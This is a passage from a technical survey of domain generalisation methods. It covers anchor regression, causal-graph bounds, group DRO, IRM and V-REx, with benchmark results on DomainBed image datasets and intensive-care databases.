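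In the two-drug example, both slopes are 9 and the best one is 4. If the first drug's dose shifts by up to $\sqrt5$, the mean square of the second drug's shift is at most 4, and the two shifts are uncorrelated, the worst-case risk is 40.4 for anchor regression with $\gamma=7.5$, 41.9 for OLS and 21.4 for the best predictor. The 1.5 points that anchor regression gains on the first drug are small compared with the 19 points that still separate it from the best predictor.

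When *all* test shifts are in new directions, the errors of anchor regression and OLS both grow linearly. Kostin and colleagues conclude that they grow at the same rate, but the formulas give equal slopes in general only if the covariates' noise in the seen directions is uncorrelated with their noise in the new ones. Suppose two covariates each have noise variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and each has covariance 1 with the residual $Y-X^\top\beta_{\mathcal S}$. Only the first shifts in training, with mean square 1. OLS gives the second covariate a coefficient of 0.86, and anchor regression moves this towards 1 as $\gamma$ grows. With $C_{\ker}=2$, the slope rises from 8.2 to 9. The penalty makes the model rely less on the link between the outcome and the covariate that shifted, and more on the other covariate, which looks stable only because it did not shift in training. Anchor regression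 can therefore do worse than OLS under new shifts.

### Synthetic data and gene knockdowns

Kostin and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data with 15 covariates and seven training environments. One environment was the reference, and each of the other six had a random mean shift of length 1, so the shifts spanned six dimensions. Outside that span, they made the true coefficients as unfavourable as possible, opposite in direction to the association that confounding produces.

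When test shifts occurred only in the six directions seen in training, the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor levelled off as $\gamma$ rose from 0 to 10, while the error of OLS rose linearly. The researchers then fixed $\gamma$ at 40 and added shifts in two new directions, with $\gamma'$ between 0 and 2. All three errors now rose linearly, but much more steeply for OLS and anchor regression. The error of the worst-case robust predictor stayed close to the theoretical lower bound. The researchers had given this predictor the correct $\gamma'$ and chosen adversarial coefficients, so the simulation confirms the worst-case formula but does not estimate a typical loss.

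The second experiment used gene activity measured in 162,751 single cells. In some cells, researchers had used CRISPR interference to suppress, or *knock down*, a single gene. Kostin and colleagues selected 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells and predicted each from the three genes most strongly associated with it. Each training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was knocked down, so there were three training sets per target gene and 84 in total.

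In each test set, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had an unseen knockdown, of one of the other two predictor genes. The rest were other cells with the same knockdown as in training. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift by using only the cells in which the suppressed gene's activity was closest to its normal average or by including more extreme ones. They compared their predictor with OLS, anchor regression, DRIG and invariant causal prediction (ICP), Peters and colleagues' method of searching for covariates with an invariant relation to the outcome.

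| Share of unseen knockdowns | Ranking by mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0% | Anchor regression and DRIG do best |
| 33% | Worst-case robust predictor does best; anchor regression and DRIG do worse than OLS |
| 67% | Same order, with a larger gap between the worst-case robust predictor and the anchor methods |
| 100% | Same order, with the largest gap |

The errors of the earlier invariance methods rose markedly as the shift grew stronger, while the error of the worst-case robust predictor stayed relatively stable. This result is better evidence than the simulation because nobody chose the true relations to suit the method, and gene regulation is unlikely to be exactly linear. However, anchor regression and DRIG both used $\gamma=50$, a strong penalty. Since anchor regression with $\gamma=1$ is OLS, a milder penalty would have brought its results closer to OLS. The experiment shows that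 a strong penalty can make predictions worse when the new shifts are in directions absent from training, but it doesn't show how a carefully tuned penalty would have performed.

### Bounds from a causal graph

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses knowledge of the causal structure instead of limiting the size of unknown coefficients. The user draws a causal graph and, for each training environment, marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ in the new environment. A bound on the risk in the new environment must hold in every causal model consistent with the graph and the training data.

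One of the paper's examples shows how much the graph can add. The label is the parity of ten binary causes, flipped 20% of the time by hidden noise. A covariate $W$ records this noise almost perfectly in training but is useless in the new environment. In every environment, a covariate $Z$ copies the label 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers.

| Classifier uses | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
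|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal predictor has a constant error, but predicting from $Z$, an effect of the label, gives a far lower error in the new environment. Using $Z$ is justified because, according to the graph, the mechanism that generates it does not change.

To compute a bound, Jalaldoust and colleagues divide the population into types. In their simplest case, a binary covariate $X$ influences a binary label $Y$, and a hidden cause may influence both. Each individual has one of two values of $X$ and one of four responses: $Y$ is always 0, always 1, equal to $X$ or opposite to $X$. The shares of these eight types fully describe an environment. They must reproduce the training data, and the graph requires some of them to match between environments. The bound is the highest error in the new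 environment over all shares that meet these conditions.

When there is hidden confounding, low error in two training environments guarantees very little about error in a new environment, even one that shares a mechanism with each. Suppose a classifier always predicts the opposite of $X$, and its error is about 11% in the first training environment and 6% in the second. If the new environment has the same mechanism for $Y$ as the first and the same mechanism for $X$ as the second, the worst-case error is about 96%. For example, the new environment might give $X=0$ to nearly everyone whose label is always 0, which neither training environment rules out.

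The number of types grows extremely fast with the number of causes. A label with ten binary causes has $2^{1024}$ possible responses. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore represent the mechanisms by neural networks, which share parameters wherever the mechanisms agree according to the graph, and use gradient steps to search for the worst case. They also introduce *Causal Robust Optimization*, which repeats this search to find the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk.

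### How many randomly drawn environments suffice

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat the training environments as random draws from a distribution over environments, as in the quantile approach of Eastwood and colleagues. They make no assumption about causes or shift directions. They look for a classifier whose error exceeds a threshold $\tau$ in at most a small share of new environments. Their key assumption is that some classifier in the chosen class has error below $\tau$ by a margin in every environment.

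The number of environments required depends on the *domain shattering dimension* $d$, which is the size of the largest shattered set of environments. A set is *shattered* with margin $\alpha$ if, for each of its subsets, some classifier has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment of the subset and above $\tau$ in the rest of the set. When $d$ is large, good performance in some environments is weak evidence of good performance in others.

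Dwork and colleagues analyse the classifier with the lowest maximum error over the $n$ training environments, which is the group DRO objective. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error exceeds $\tau$ in a share of new environments of order at most

$$\frac{d\log^2n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

In general, no algorithm can do better by more than the factor $\log^2n$. The proof of this lower bound uses a slightly larger family of environments and a somewhat stricter threshold. The dimension $d$ is at most of order $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. However, $d$ can be much smaller, and it is 1 if all environments are sufficiently similar.

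Ordinary ERM has no such guarantee. Suppose one classifier has an error of 0.3 in every hospital, and another has an error of 0 in half of all hospitals and 0.5 in the rest. With many equally large training hospitals, ERM chooses the second classifier because its average error is 0.25. Group DRO chooses it only if every training hospital comes from the half where its error is 0. With ten training hospitals, the probability of this is about 0.1%.

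The theorem also requires enough data in each environment to estimate every classifier's error accurately. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, argues that each environment needs fewer samples as environments are added, but never fewer than a certain minimum. Those bounds apply to average error, not worst-case error.

### What each approach has to assume

| Approach | Assumptions from outside the data | What it bounds |
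|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robust risk | Linear model; limits on the new shifts and on the causal coefficients | Highest squared error over the allowed shifts |
| Partial transportability | Causal graph, including which mechanisms may change | Highest expected loss in the new environment |
| Domain shattering dimension | Randomly drawn environments; one classifier that works in all of them | Share of environments with an error above a threshold |

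For the second drug, assuming a limit on $\theta$ gives a finite worst case but may require leaving the drug out of the prediction. Assuming a causal graph with no hidden common cause of the drug's dose and the blood value gives $\theta=1$, because the observed association is then the causal effect. If the graph includes such a cause, $\theta$ remains unknown.

Random sampling also leaves $\theta$ unknown, but it limits the share of hospitals where $\theta$ matters. If none of nine randomly drawn hospitals has an unusual policy for the second drug, one can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 28% of all hospitals do. However, hospitals that share their data are rarely a random sample, and the bound does not help a hospital that already knows its policy is different.

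## Results on image and text benchmarks

All the guarantees so far depend on assumptions about the new environment. Training on some environments and testing on another avoids these assumptions, but the result holds only for the environments tested. Most such tests of group DRO, IRM and V-REx use image datasets, and researchers call environments "domains" in this literature.

For a long time, published scores were hard to compare because each paper used its own network, training procedure and way of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) collected results from a decade of papers. It lists an accuracy of 71.1% for risk extrapolation on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *DSP-Reg* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives 84.9% for V-REx on the same dataset. Most of that difference probably comes from the network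 and the training procedure.

### DomainBed

To make comparisons fair, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built *DomainBed*, a software package that runs every algorithm under the same conditions. It contains seven datasets.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Six rotation angles from 0° to 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
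| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product images, real-world images | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | Four locations of wildlife cameras | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real images, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

The researchers held out each domain in turn and trained on the others. Every algorithm got the same tuning budget of 20 random combinations of settings per held-out domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so the reported errors reflect chance variation in the search. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

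The initial release compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM and group DRO. With settings chosen on the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of the network's features similar across domains, had the highest average, 67.2%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

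ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison, for example by 2.0 points on Office-Home. They suggest four reasons: a larger network (ResNet-50), stronger data augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They point out that this does not refute the earlier papers, since the competing methods might gain from the same improvements.

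### Scores for all four methods

The first DomainBed comparison did not include V-REx. Han and colleagues list its results with those of the other three methods, all obtained using ResNet-50 and settings chosen on the training domains. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the held-out domains of each dataset.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
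|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 0.9 | 77.5 ± 0.9 | 66.5 ± 0.4 | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 40.9 ± 0.6 | 63.3 |
| IRM | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 61.6 |
| Group DRO | 84.4 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 33.3 ± 0.2 | 60.7 |
| V-REx | 84.9 ± 0.6 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 46.4 ± 0.6 | 33.6 ± 2.9 | 61.9 |

ERM's lead comes largely from DomainNet, where the other three methods are at least 7 points behind. Without that dataset, the averages are 68.9% for ERM, 68.5% for IRM, 67.6% for group DRO and 69.0% for V-REx.

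Wong and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained ERM, IRM and V-REx on identical features from a network already trained with ERM. On DomainNet, ERM reached 33.5%, V-REx 26.6% and IRM 22.7%. Averaged over the other four datasets, IRM and V-REx scored 0.3 and 0.4 points higher than ERM. Wong and colleagues chose settings using data from the test domain, so the scores are optimistic for all three methods.

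It is not clear why DomainNet is so difficult for the robust methods. Group DRO may put too much weight on one hard training domain, as in the earlier examples with unequal noise. That domain could be infographics, since ERM classified only 19.2% of them correctly when they were held out. In the original DomainBed results, group DRO's accuracy was 15% to 31% lower than ERM's, in relative terms, on each of the five test domains for which the training data included infographics. It was only 11% lower when infographics were held out, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

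Two features of DomainBed may also put group DRO at a disadvantage. Its groups are whole domains, not the combinations of label and attribute used in Waterbirds. Its hyperparameter search also covers $\ell_2$ penalties only up to 0.01, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used values 10 to 100 times as large on their image datasets. Coefficients from different training procedures are not strictly comparable, but DomainBed may never have tested group DRO with the strong regularisation that its best results depended on.

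None of these comparisons includes anchor regression, probably because its theory concerns linear models with a numerical outcome, while DomainBed's tasks have up to 345 classes and require neural networks.

### Choosing settings without the new domain

In ordinary machine learning, one chooses settings such as the learning rate or the penalty weight on validation data from the population of interest. In domain generalisation no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat the choice of settings as part of the learning problem and regard an algorithm without a rule for it as incomplete. They compared three rules:

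- *Training-domain validation* sets aside a fifth of each training domain and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled validation data. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains a model without each training domain in turn, tests it there, and chooses the settings with the highest average accuracy. It then retrains on all training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains are random draws from one distribution of domains.
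- *Test-domain validation* chooses the settings with the highest accuracy on data from the held-out domain itself. Nobody could do this with a truly new domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmark. They limited it to the final model from each of the 20 settings.

IRM's average accuracy on Colored MNIST was 51.8% with training-domain validation, 36.3% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation and 70.2% with test-domain validation. The scores for the individual domains explain these differences. Each table cell gives ERM's accuracy, then IRM's.

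| How often colour agrees with the label in the held-out domain | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7 / 72.0 | 46.0 / 49.3 | 72.3 / 72.7 |
| 80% | 73.2 / 73.2 | 46.6 / 49.5 | 73.1 / 72.8 |
| 10% | 10.0 / 10.1 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 30.0 / 65.2 |
| Average | 52.0 / 51.8 | 34.2 / 36.3 | 58.5 / 70.2 |

Only holding out the last of the three domains creates the problem for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset. When the 90% domain is held out, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other. The average is 45%, so colour is nearly useless on the pooled data and ERM learns shape by itself. The same happens when the 80% domain is held out.

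When the 10% domain is held out, colour predicts the label well in both training domains. Training-domain validation therefore favours models that rely on colour, and IRM does no better than ERM. With test-domain validation, IRM is 35 points ahead of ERM. The search thus included settings at which the penalty works, but training-domain validation did not select them.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation fails in a different way. When the 90% domain is held out, each candidate model trains on one of the remaining two domains and is tested on the other. With a single training domain, IRM cannot compare domains, and colour predicts the label better than shape does. A colour classifier trained on the 80% domain is right only 10% of the time in the 10% domain, and one trained on the 10% domain learns the reverse rule and is right 20% of the time in the 80% domain. Settings at which the network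 learns almost nothing score about 50%, so they look best. This probably explains why the chosen models perform at chance level.

The choice of validation rule also matters on real photographs. On TerraIncognita, test-domain validation raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%. ERM differed far less from either IRM or group DRO under training-domain validation. Across all seven datasets, IRM averaged 69.2% under test-domain validation, slightly above ERM's 68.9%, but without Colored MNIST its average was 1.8 points below ERM's.

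### The worst held-out domain

Most tables report the average accuracy over held-out domains, even for methods designed to limit the worst case. Readers can find the lowest accuracy for each method from DomainBed's detailed results. The cells below give results for ERM, IRM and group DRO in that order. The averages in the second column come from training-domain validation.

| Dataset | Average over domains | Worst domain, training-domain validation | Worst domain, test-domain validation |
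|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 / 51.8 / 52.0 | 10.0 / 10.1 / 10.0 | 30.0 / 65.2 / 37.4 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 / 97.9 / 98.1 | 95.6 / 95.5 / 95.9 | 96.0 / 95.7 / 96.2 |
| VLCS | 77.4 / 78.1 / 77.2 | 63.3 / 65.0 / 62.5 | 65.2 / 64.7 / 66.4 |
| PACS | 85.7 / 84.4 / 84.1 | 77.9 / 77.6 / 72.1 | 80.4 / 75.9 / 80.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 / 66.6 / 66.9 | 53.4 / 52.3 / 52.9 | 54.0 / 53.4 / 54.4 |
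| TerraIncognita | 47.2 / 47.9 / 47.0 | 37.6 / 38.1 / 40.1 | 43.3 / 42.4 / 44.1 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 / 35.7 / 33.7 | 12.8 / 11.8 / 8.8 | 13.4 / 11.8 / 9.0 |
| Mean | 67.0 / 66.0 / 65.5 | 50.1 / 50.1 / 48.9 | 54.6 / 58.4 / 55.4 |

With training-domain validation, ranking the methods by their worst domain instead of their average changes the order on only two datasets. On Colored MNIST, the change is 0.1 point. On TerraIncognita, group DRO moves from last place to first, but its lead of 2.5 points over ERM is within the margin of error. With leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, group DRO trails ERM by 6.5 points on that dataset.

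On PACS, group DRO trails ERM by 1.6 points on average but by 5.8 points in the worst domain, because it classified only 72.1% of the sketches correctly. With test-domain validation, its accuracy on sketches rises to 80.6%, slightly above ERM. Much of the deficit therefore comes from the settings selected using training-domain validation.

Under test-domain validation, group DRO has a higher worst-domain accuracy than ERM on six of the seven datasets. Most of these leads are less than one point and could be due to chance, but they are consistent with the aim of a worst-case method. DomainBed's standard rules for choosing settings all use average accuracy, which suits ERM. Choosing by average accuracy also hurt group DRO in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues. A rule based on the lowest accuracy among the training domains would match group DRO's objective better, but it would be noisy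 with only two to five training domains.

Even the worst domain in this table is the worst of at most six. Its accuracy says little about a seventh kind of image.

### What the datasets test

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that on every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. For example, a sketch of a cat is still labelled "cat". There is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM under pure covariate shift of this kind, so its failure to do so is not evidence against the theory behind it. The failure does show that the penalty brings little benefit on the kind of shift in these datasets.

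Comparing the selection rules supports this reading. If a feature helps in training but misleads in the new domain, accuracy on the training domains would favour settings that rely on it. Choosing settings with test data should then give a clear improvement, provided that some settings avoid the feature. For ERM, the improvement was 6.5 points on Colored MNIST, 5.5 on TerraIncognita, 1.4 on PACS, and at most 0.4 on the other four datasets. Selecting on the training domains therefore worked nearly as well as selecting on the new domain for most of DomainBed, which suggests that most of its datasets are weak tests of whether a method ignores misleading correlations. TerraIncognita may be a better test, perhaps because each camera has a fixed background.

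*Localized Adversarial Domain Generalization* (2022) makes a related criticism. On some DomainBed datasets, ERM does about as well in new domains as in the training domains, so there is little for another method to improve. Only the two MNIST datasets are synthetic, although the paper describes the whole collection that way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubt that some of the tasks are realistic. They point out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few. They suggest using medical images from different hospitals or driving scenes from different cities instead.

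*Localized Adversarial Domain Generalization* uses WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. One of these, iWildCam, tests models on new cameras, and Eastwood and colleagues found that group DRO did worse than ERM on it. CivilComments, another WILDS dataset, instead tests models on groups that are also in the training data.

The same limitation applies to MultiNLI, the text dataset on which group DRO most clearly outperformed simple balancing, so that result does not show how well the method would perform on text from a new source.

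### Baselines in newer papers

DomainBed remains a common test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) credits it with standardising networks, data splits and augmentation across the field. Scores for the same algorithm still differ between papers. The table compares three papers that report ERM and CORAL with ResNet-50 and settings chosen on the training domains. The third is *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026).

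| Paper | ERM, PACS | ERM, Office-Home | ERM, TerraIncognita | ERM, DomainNet | ERM, mean | CORAL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| Han and colleagues | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 59.8 | 61.0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 59.8 | 58.1 |

CORAL is slightly better than ERM in the first paper, 1.2 points better in the second and 1.7 points worse in the third. Differences of one or two points therefore mean little unless a paper runs all methods in its own set-up, as Wong and colleagues did. If authors copy baseline scores from earlier work, a newer training procedure can be mistaken for a better algorithm. Han and colleagues' new method, DSP-Reg, averages 66.7% over five datasets. Its 3.4-point lead over ERM is larger than the discrepancies between papers, but its 0.4-point lead over the next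 best methods is not.

### Pretrained networks

All the DomainBed networks for photographs and drawings start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, so held-out photographs are less new to them than held-out sketches. In the original PACS results, ERM correctly classified 97.8% of held-out photographs and 77.9% of held-out cartoons.

Changing the pretrained network can matter more than changing the algorithm. Nguyen and colleagues report results for ERM with two networks, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. DeiT-S is a small *vision transformer*, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate.

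| Dataset | ERM with ResNet-50 | ERM with DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.8 ± 0.8 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Office-Home | 66.6 ± 0.4 | 72.2 ± 0.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 ± 0.8 | 42.0 ± 0.8 |
| DomainNet | 41.6 ± 0.2 | 47.3 ± 0.2 |
| Average | 59.8 | 61.9 |

The transformer gains more than 5 points on Office-Home and DomainNet but loses 5.2 on TerraIncognita. A better pretrained network does not help against every shift, and the loss is not visible in the average. Both networks are small by current standards, and the comparison includes neither group DRO nor the invariance penalties, so it cannot show whether these methods still improve a much larger pretrained model.

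### How strongly to align domains

Many algorithms in DomainBed train the network to produce similar features in every domain. CORAL does this for the features as a whole, while other methods compare only examples with the same label. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the requirement does more harm as domains are added. If the features must have the same distribution, given the label, in every training domain, each additional domain adds constraints. The best features that satisfy all of them can't be more informative about the label than before, and are usually less so.

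This can be true alongside the earlier result that IRM needs more environments than there are environmental features, though the two seem to conflict. Additional environments expose features that only appear to be invariant, but strict alignment also discards features that are useful in most domains and absent from one.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the argument on rotated and coloured digits, increasing the number of training domains while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. The table shows CORAL's test accuracy at different penalty strengths.

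| Penalty strength | Highest accuracy at any number of domains | Accuracy with the most domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.96 | 69.38 |
| 10 | 71.64 | 68.77 |
| 100 | 70.10 | 66.46 |
| 250 | 68.75 | 63.67 |
| 500 | 67.69 | 59.78 |

At every penalty strength, accuracy was lower with the most domains than at its peak, and the drop grew from 2.6 points at the weakest penalty to 7.9 at the strongest. Strong alignment clearly reduced accuracy, but the experiment does not show that mild alignment helps, because the comparison has no model without a penalty.

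An experiment on PACS compares results with and without alignment. The network combines several small sub-networks, called experts, and learns which of them to use for each image. Without alignment it reached 89.1% accuracy. Aligning all domains lowered this to 87.1%, while aligning only the domains that share an expert gave 89.0%, no better than leaving alignment out. The full method reached 90.9%, but it also includes terms that make the choice of expert more decisive and spread the images more evenly over the experts. Selective alignment thus avoided the drop caused by aligning all domains, but it improved on the network without alignment only when combined with these other terms.

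Han and colleagues offer better evidence that a moderate penalty can help. Their method, DSP-Reg, measures how strongly each network parameter affects the loss in each training domain, and penalises the parameters whose effect differs most between domains. On PACS, they report an average accuracy of 87.5% with the penalty and 85.5% without it. Accuracy on sketches, the worst domain, rose from 79.3% to 81.4%. When the penalty weighted all parameters equally, average accuracy was only 85.8%, so most of the gain depends on comparing domains. Accuracy was highest at a penalty weight of 0.001 and fell at 0.01 and 0.1.

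## Results on hospital, gene-expression and tabular data

Image benchmarks provide little evidence about anchor regression, because DomainBed does not include it. The method's linear theory is better suited to hospital records, gene measurements and other numerical tables, where the relation between covariates and outcome is also more likely to change from one source to the next.

### Group DRO and V-REx in intensive care

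Rockenschaub and colleagues, whose kidney-injury results for ERM appeared in the first section, also trained their networks with group DRO, V-REx and three other methods. They held out each of their four databases in turn and trained on the other three to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. They did not test IRM, but V-REx is closely related to it, as is Fishr, which penalises differences in the variance of gradients. Each cell gives the AUROC for ERM, group DRO and V-REx, in that order.

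| Held-out database | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb (Netherlands) | 0.819 / 0.823 / 0.822 | 0.856 / 0.856 / 0.802 | 0.742 / 0.728 / 0.674 |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | 0.791 / 0.801 / 0.791 | 0.683 / 0.686 / 0.754 | 0.746 / 0.734 / 0.688 |
| eICU (United States) | 0.827 / 0.826 / 0.818 | 0.804 / 0.815 / 0.656 | 0.711 / 0.714 / 0.672 |
| MIMIC-IV (United States) | 0.833 / 0.848 / 0.824 | 0.835 / 0.833 / 0.746 | 0.787 / 0.785 / 0.728 |
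| Lowest of the four | 0.791 / 0.801 / 0.791 | 0.683 / 0.686 / 0.656 | 0.711 / 0.714 / 0.672 |

Group DRO's lowest AUROC was above ERM's in all three tasks, but by at most 0.010, which is close to the standard errors. Group DRO was the only method that never did significantly worse than ERM, and it did significantly better in two of the 12 comparisons. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the significance threshold was p < 0.1, and chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 12 comparisons.

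V-REx had the largest gain of any method and also some of the largest drops. For kidney injury, it raised the AUROC on Swiss patients from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it by 0.148 on eICU. For sepsis, it did worse than ERM on all four databases. This may be because the noise differs between databases. The share of stays with kidney injury ranged from 18.6% to 41.7%, so even equally good predictions would have different losses in different databases, and V-REx penalises such differences. Fishr did even worse than V-REx on sepsis, with AUROCs between 0.562 and 0.616.

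Pooling the training data was more useful. A network trained on three databases usually did about as well on the fourth as the best network trained on a single database, and a user would not know in advance which database would produce the best network. Earlier studies that divided eICU into American regions found that ordinary models already transferred well between them. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that eICU, with its 208 hospitals, almost always contains a hospital similar to the one held out.

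The pooled models in this study also often overestimated risk in the new database, which AUROC does not reflect because it depends only on ranking. A stable AUROC can also be misleading. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, which looks like a successful transfer, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend also reporting the score of a model trained on the new database whenever that database is large enough, which amounts to measuring regret.

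### Anchor regression on nine databases

Londschien and colleagues applied anchor regression to nine databases covering about 400,000 patients and ten million observations. They tested each method on each of six core databases after training it on the other five. They expected the remaining three databases to differ most, so they used those only to test models trained on all six core databases.

| Database | Origin | Patients | Log creatinine: mean (standard deviation) | Role |
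|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 19,993 | 0.22 (0.59) | Core |
| eICU | 207 American hospitals | 188,257 | 0.23 (0.66) | Core |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | 0.12 (0.58) | Core |
| MIMIC-III (older records) | Boston, 2001–2008 | 27,337 | 0.23 (0.68) | Core |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston, 2008–2022 | 65,204 | 0.27 (0.65) | Core |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 21,403 | 0.12 (0.53) | Core |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago, sparser records | 22,969 | 0.25 (0.64) | Test only |
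| PICdb | Children's hospital in Zhejiang, China | 12,565 | −0.38 (0.56) | Test only |
| Zigong | Chinese hospital, suspected infections only | 2,583 | 0.05 (0.64) | Test only |

The main task was to predict the logarithm of a patient's creatinine level 24 hours ahead. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The models used 100 to 200 covariates summarising the preceding hours, and the anchor was the database label. PICdb is a severe test because the children in it have much lower creatinine levels than the patients in the core databases.

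Raising $\gamma$ above 1 in anchor boosting, the tree-based version of the method, lowered the mean squared error by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% on PICdb. In linear anchor regression, it lowered the error by 1% to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and PICdb, and by less on eICU and MIMIC-III. For predicting severe kidney injury within 48 hours, anchor boosting improved the area under the precision–recall curve, a score suited to rare events, by about 4% on PICdb and about 1% on some of the other databases. All these figures compare $\gamma=1$ with larger values that did well on the test data, so they show what the penalty can achieve when $\gamma$ is well chosen.

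Londschien and colleagues caution that errors differ between databases far more than the penalty changes them. Based on the standard deviations in the table, predicting each database's own mean for every patient would give a mean squared error of 0.28 on SICdb and 0.46 on MIMIC-III, which is 65% higher.

Theorem 1 assumes the same noise everywhere. Under that assumption, the highest errors occur where the shifts are largest, so protecting against large shifts also lowers the highest error. In these data, however, a database can have a high error just because its patients are hard to predict. Reducing the error on the most unusual database therefore may not lower the highest error across all nine.

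### Gains measured in patients

To compare databases with different noise levels, Londschien and colleagues converted each error into a number of patients. They trained models on 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target database alone, repeated this 20 times with different random samples, and took the median error at each size. The value of the external model is the number of local patients a purely local model needs to reach the same error. A low value means the target differs greatly from the training databases. Like regret, this measure compares a model with what is attainable in the same database.

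Local models needed fewer than 100 patients to match the anchor models on PICdb, so the combined records of all six core databases were of very little use there. The 3% gain on PICdb was the largest in percentage terms, but it was also relatively small when measured in numbers of local patients.

Elsewhere, small percentage gains corresponded to many patients. On MIMIC-III, a local model needed about twice as many patients to match anchor boosting at a good $\gamma$ as to match ordinary boosting. Linear anchor regression likewise doubled the number needed on eICU, SICdb and Zigong. A gain of 1% can correspond to so many patients because the error curve has nearly levelled off, so even doubling the data lowers the error only slightly.

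Overall, the improvements were greatest on the most dissimilar databases, those for which the external data were worth the fewest patients. This is consistent with the method's purpose. But the gains were not universal, and each database counts as only one new environment, no matter how many patients it contains.

### Why γ is hard to choose

In theory, $\gamma$ should reflect how large the new hospital's shift is compared with those in training. To choose $\gamma$ without outcomes from that hospital, Londschien and colleagues used the leave-one-domain-out cross-validation described in the previous section, with each training database as a domain. This usually selected a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three most distant ones. The core databases resemble one another, so leaving one out does not produce a shift as large as moving to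 a children's hospital.

Values this small do not even cover all the training databases. An earlier section gave the condition $\gamma\ge K-1$ for $K$ equally large environments. For environments of different sizes, the same calculation gives

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{N}{n_e}-1,$$

where $n_e$ is the number of observations in environment $e$ and $N$ is the total. HiRID supplies 4% of the creatinine observations in the core databases, so covering its mean shift takes a $\gamma$ of about 24. MIMIC-III requires 7.9, MIMIC-IV 1.9 and eICU 1.6. At $\gamma=4$, the linear guarantee therefore covers the individual shifts of only the two largest databases.

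Cross-validation also minimises the average error, whereas anchor regression aims to minimise the worst-case error. Choosing the $\gamma$ with the lowest *maximum* error would seem more consistent with that aim, but if noise levels differ between databases, the one that is hardest to predict would dominate the choice.

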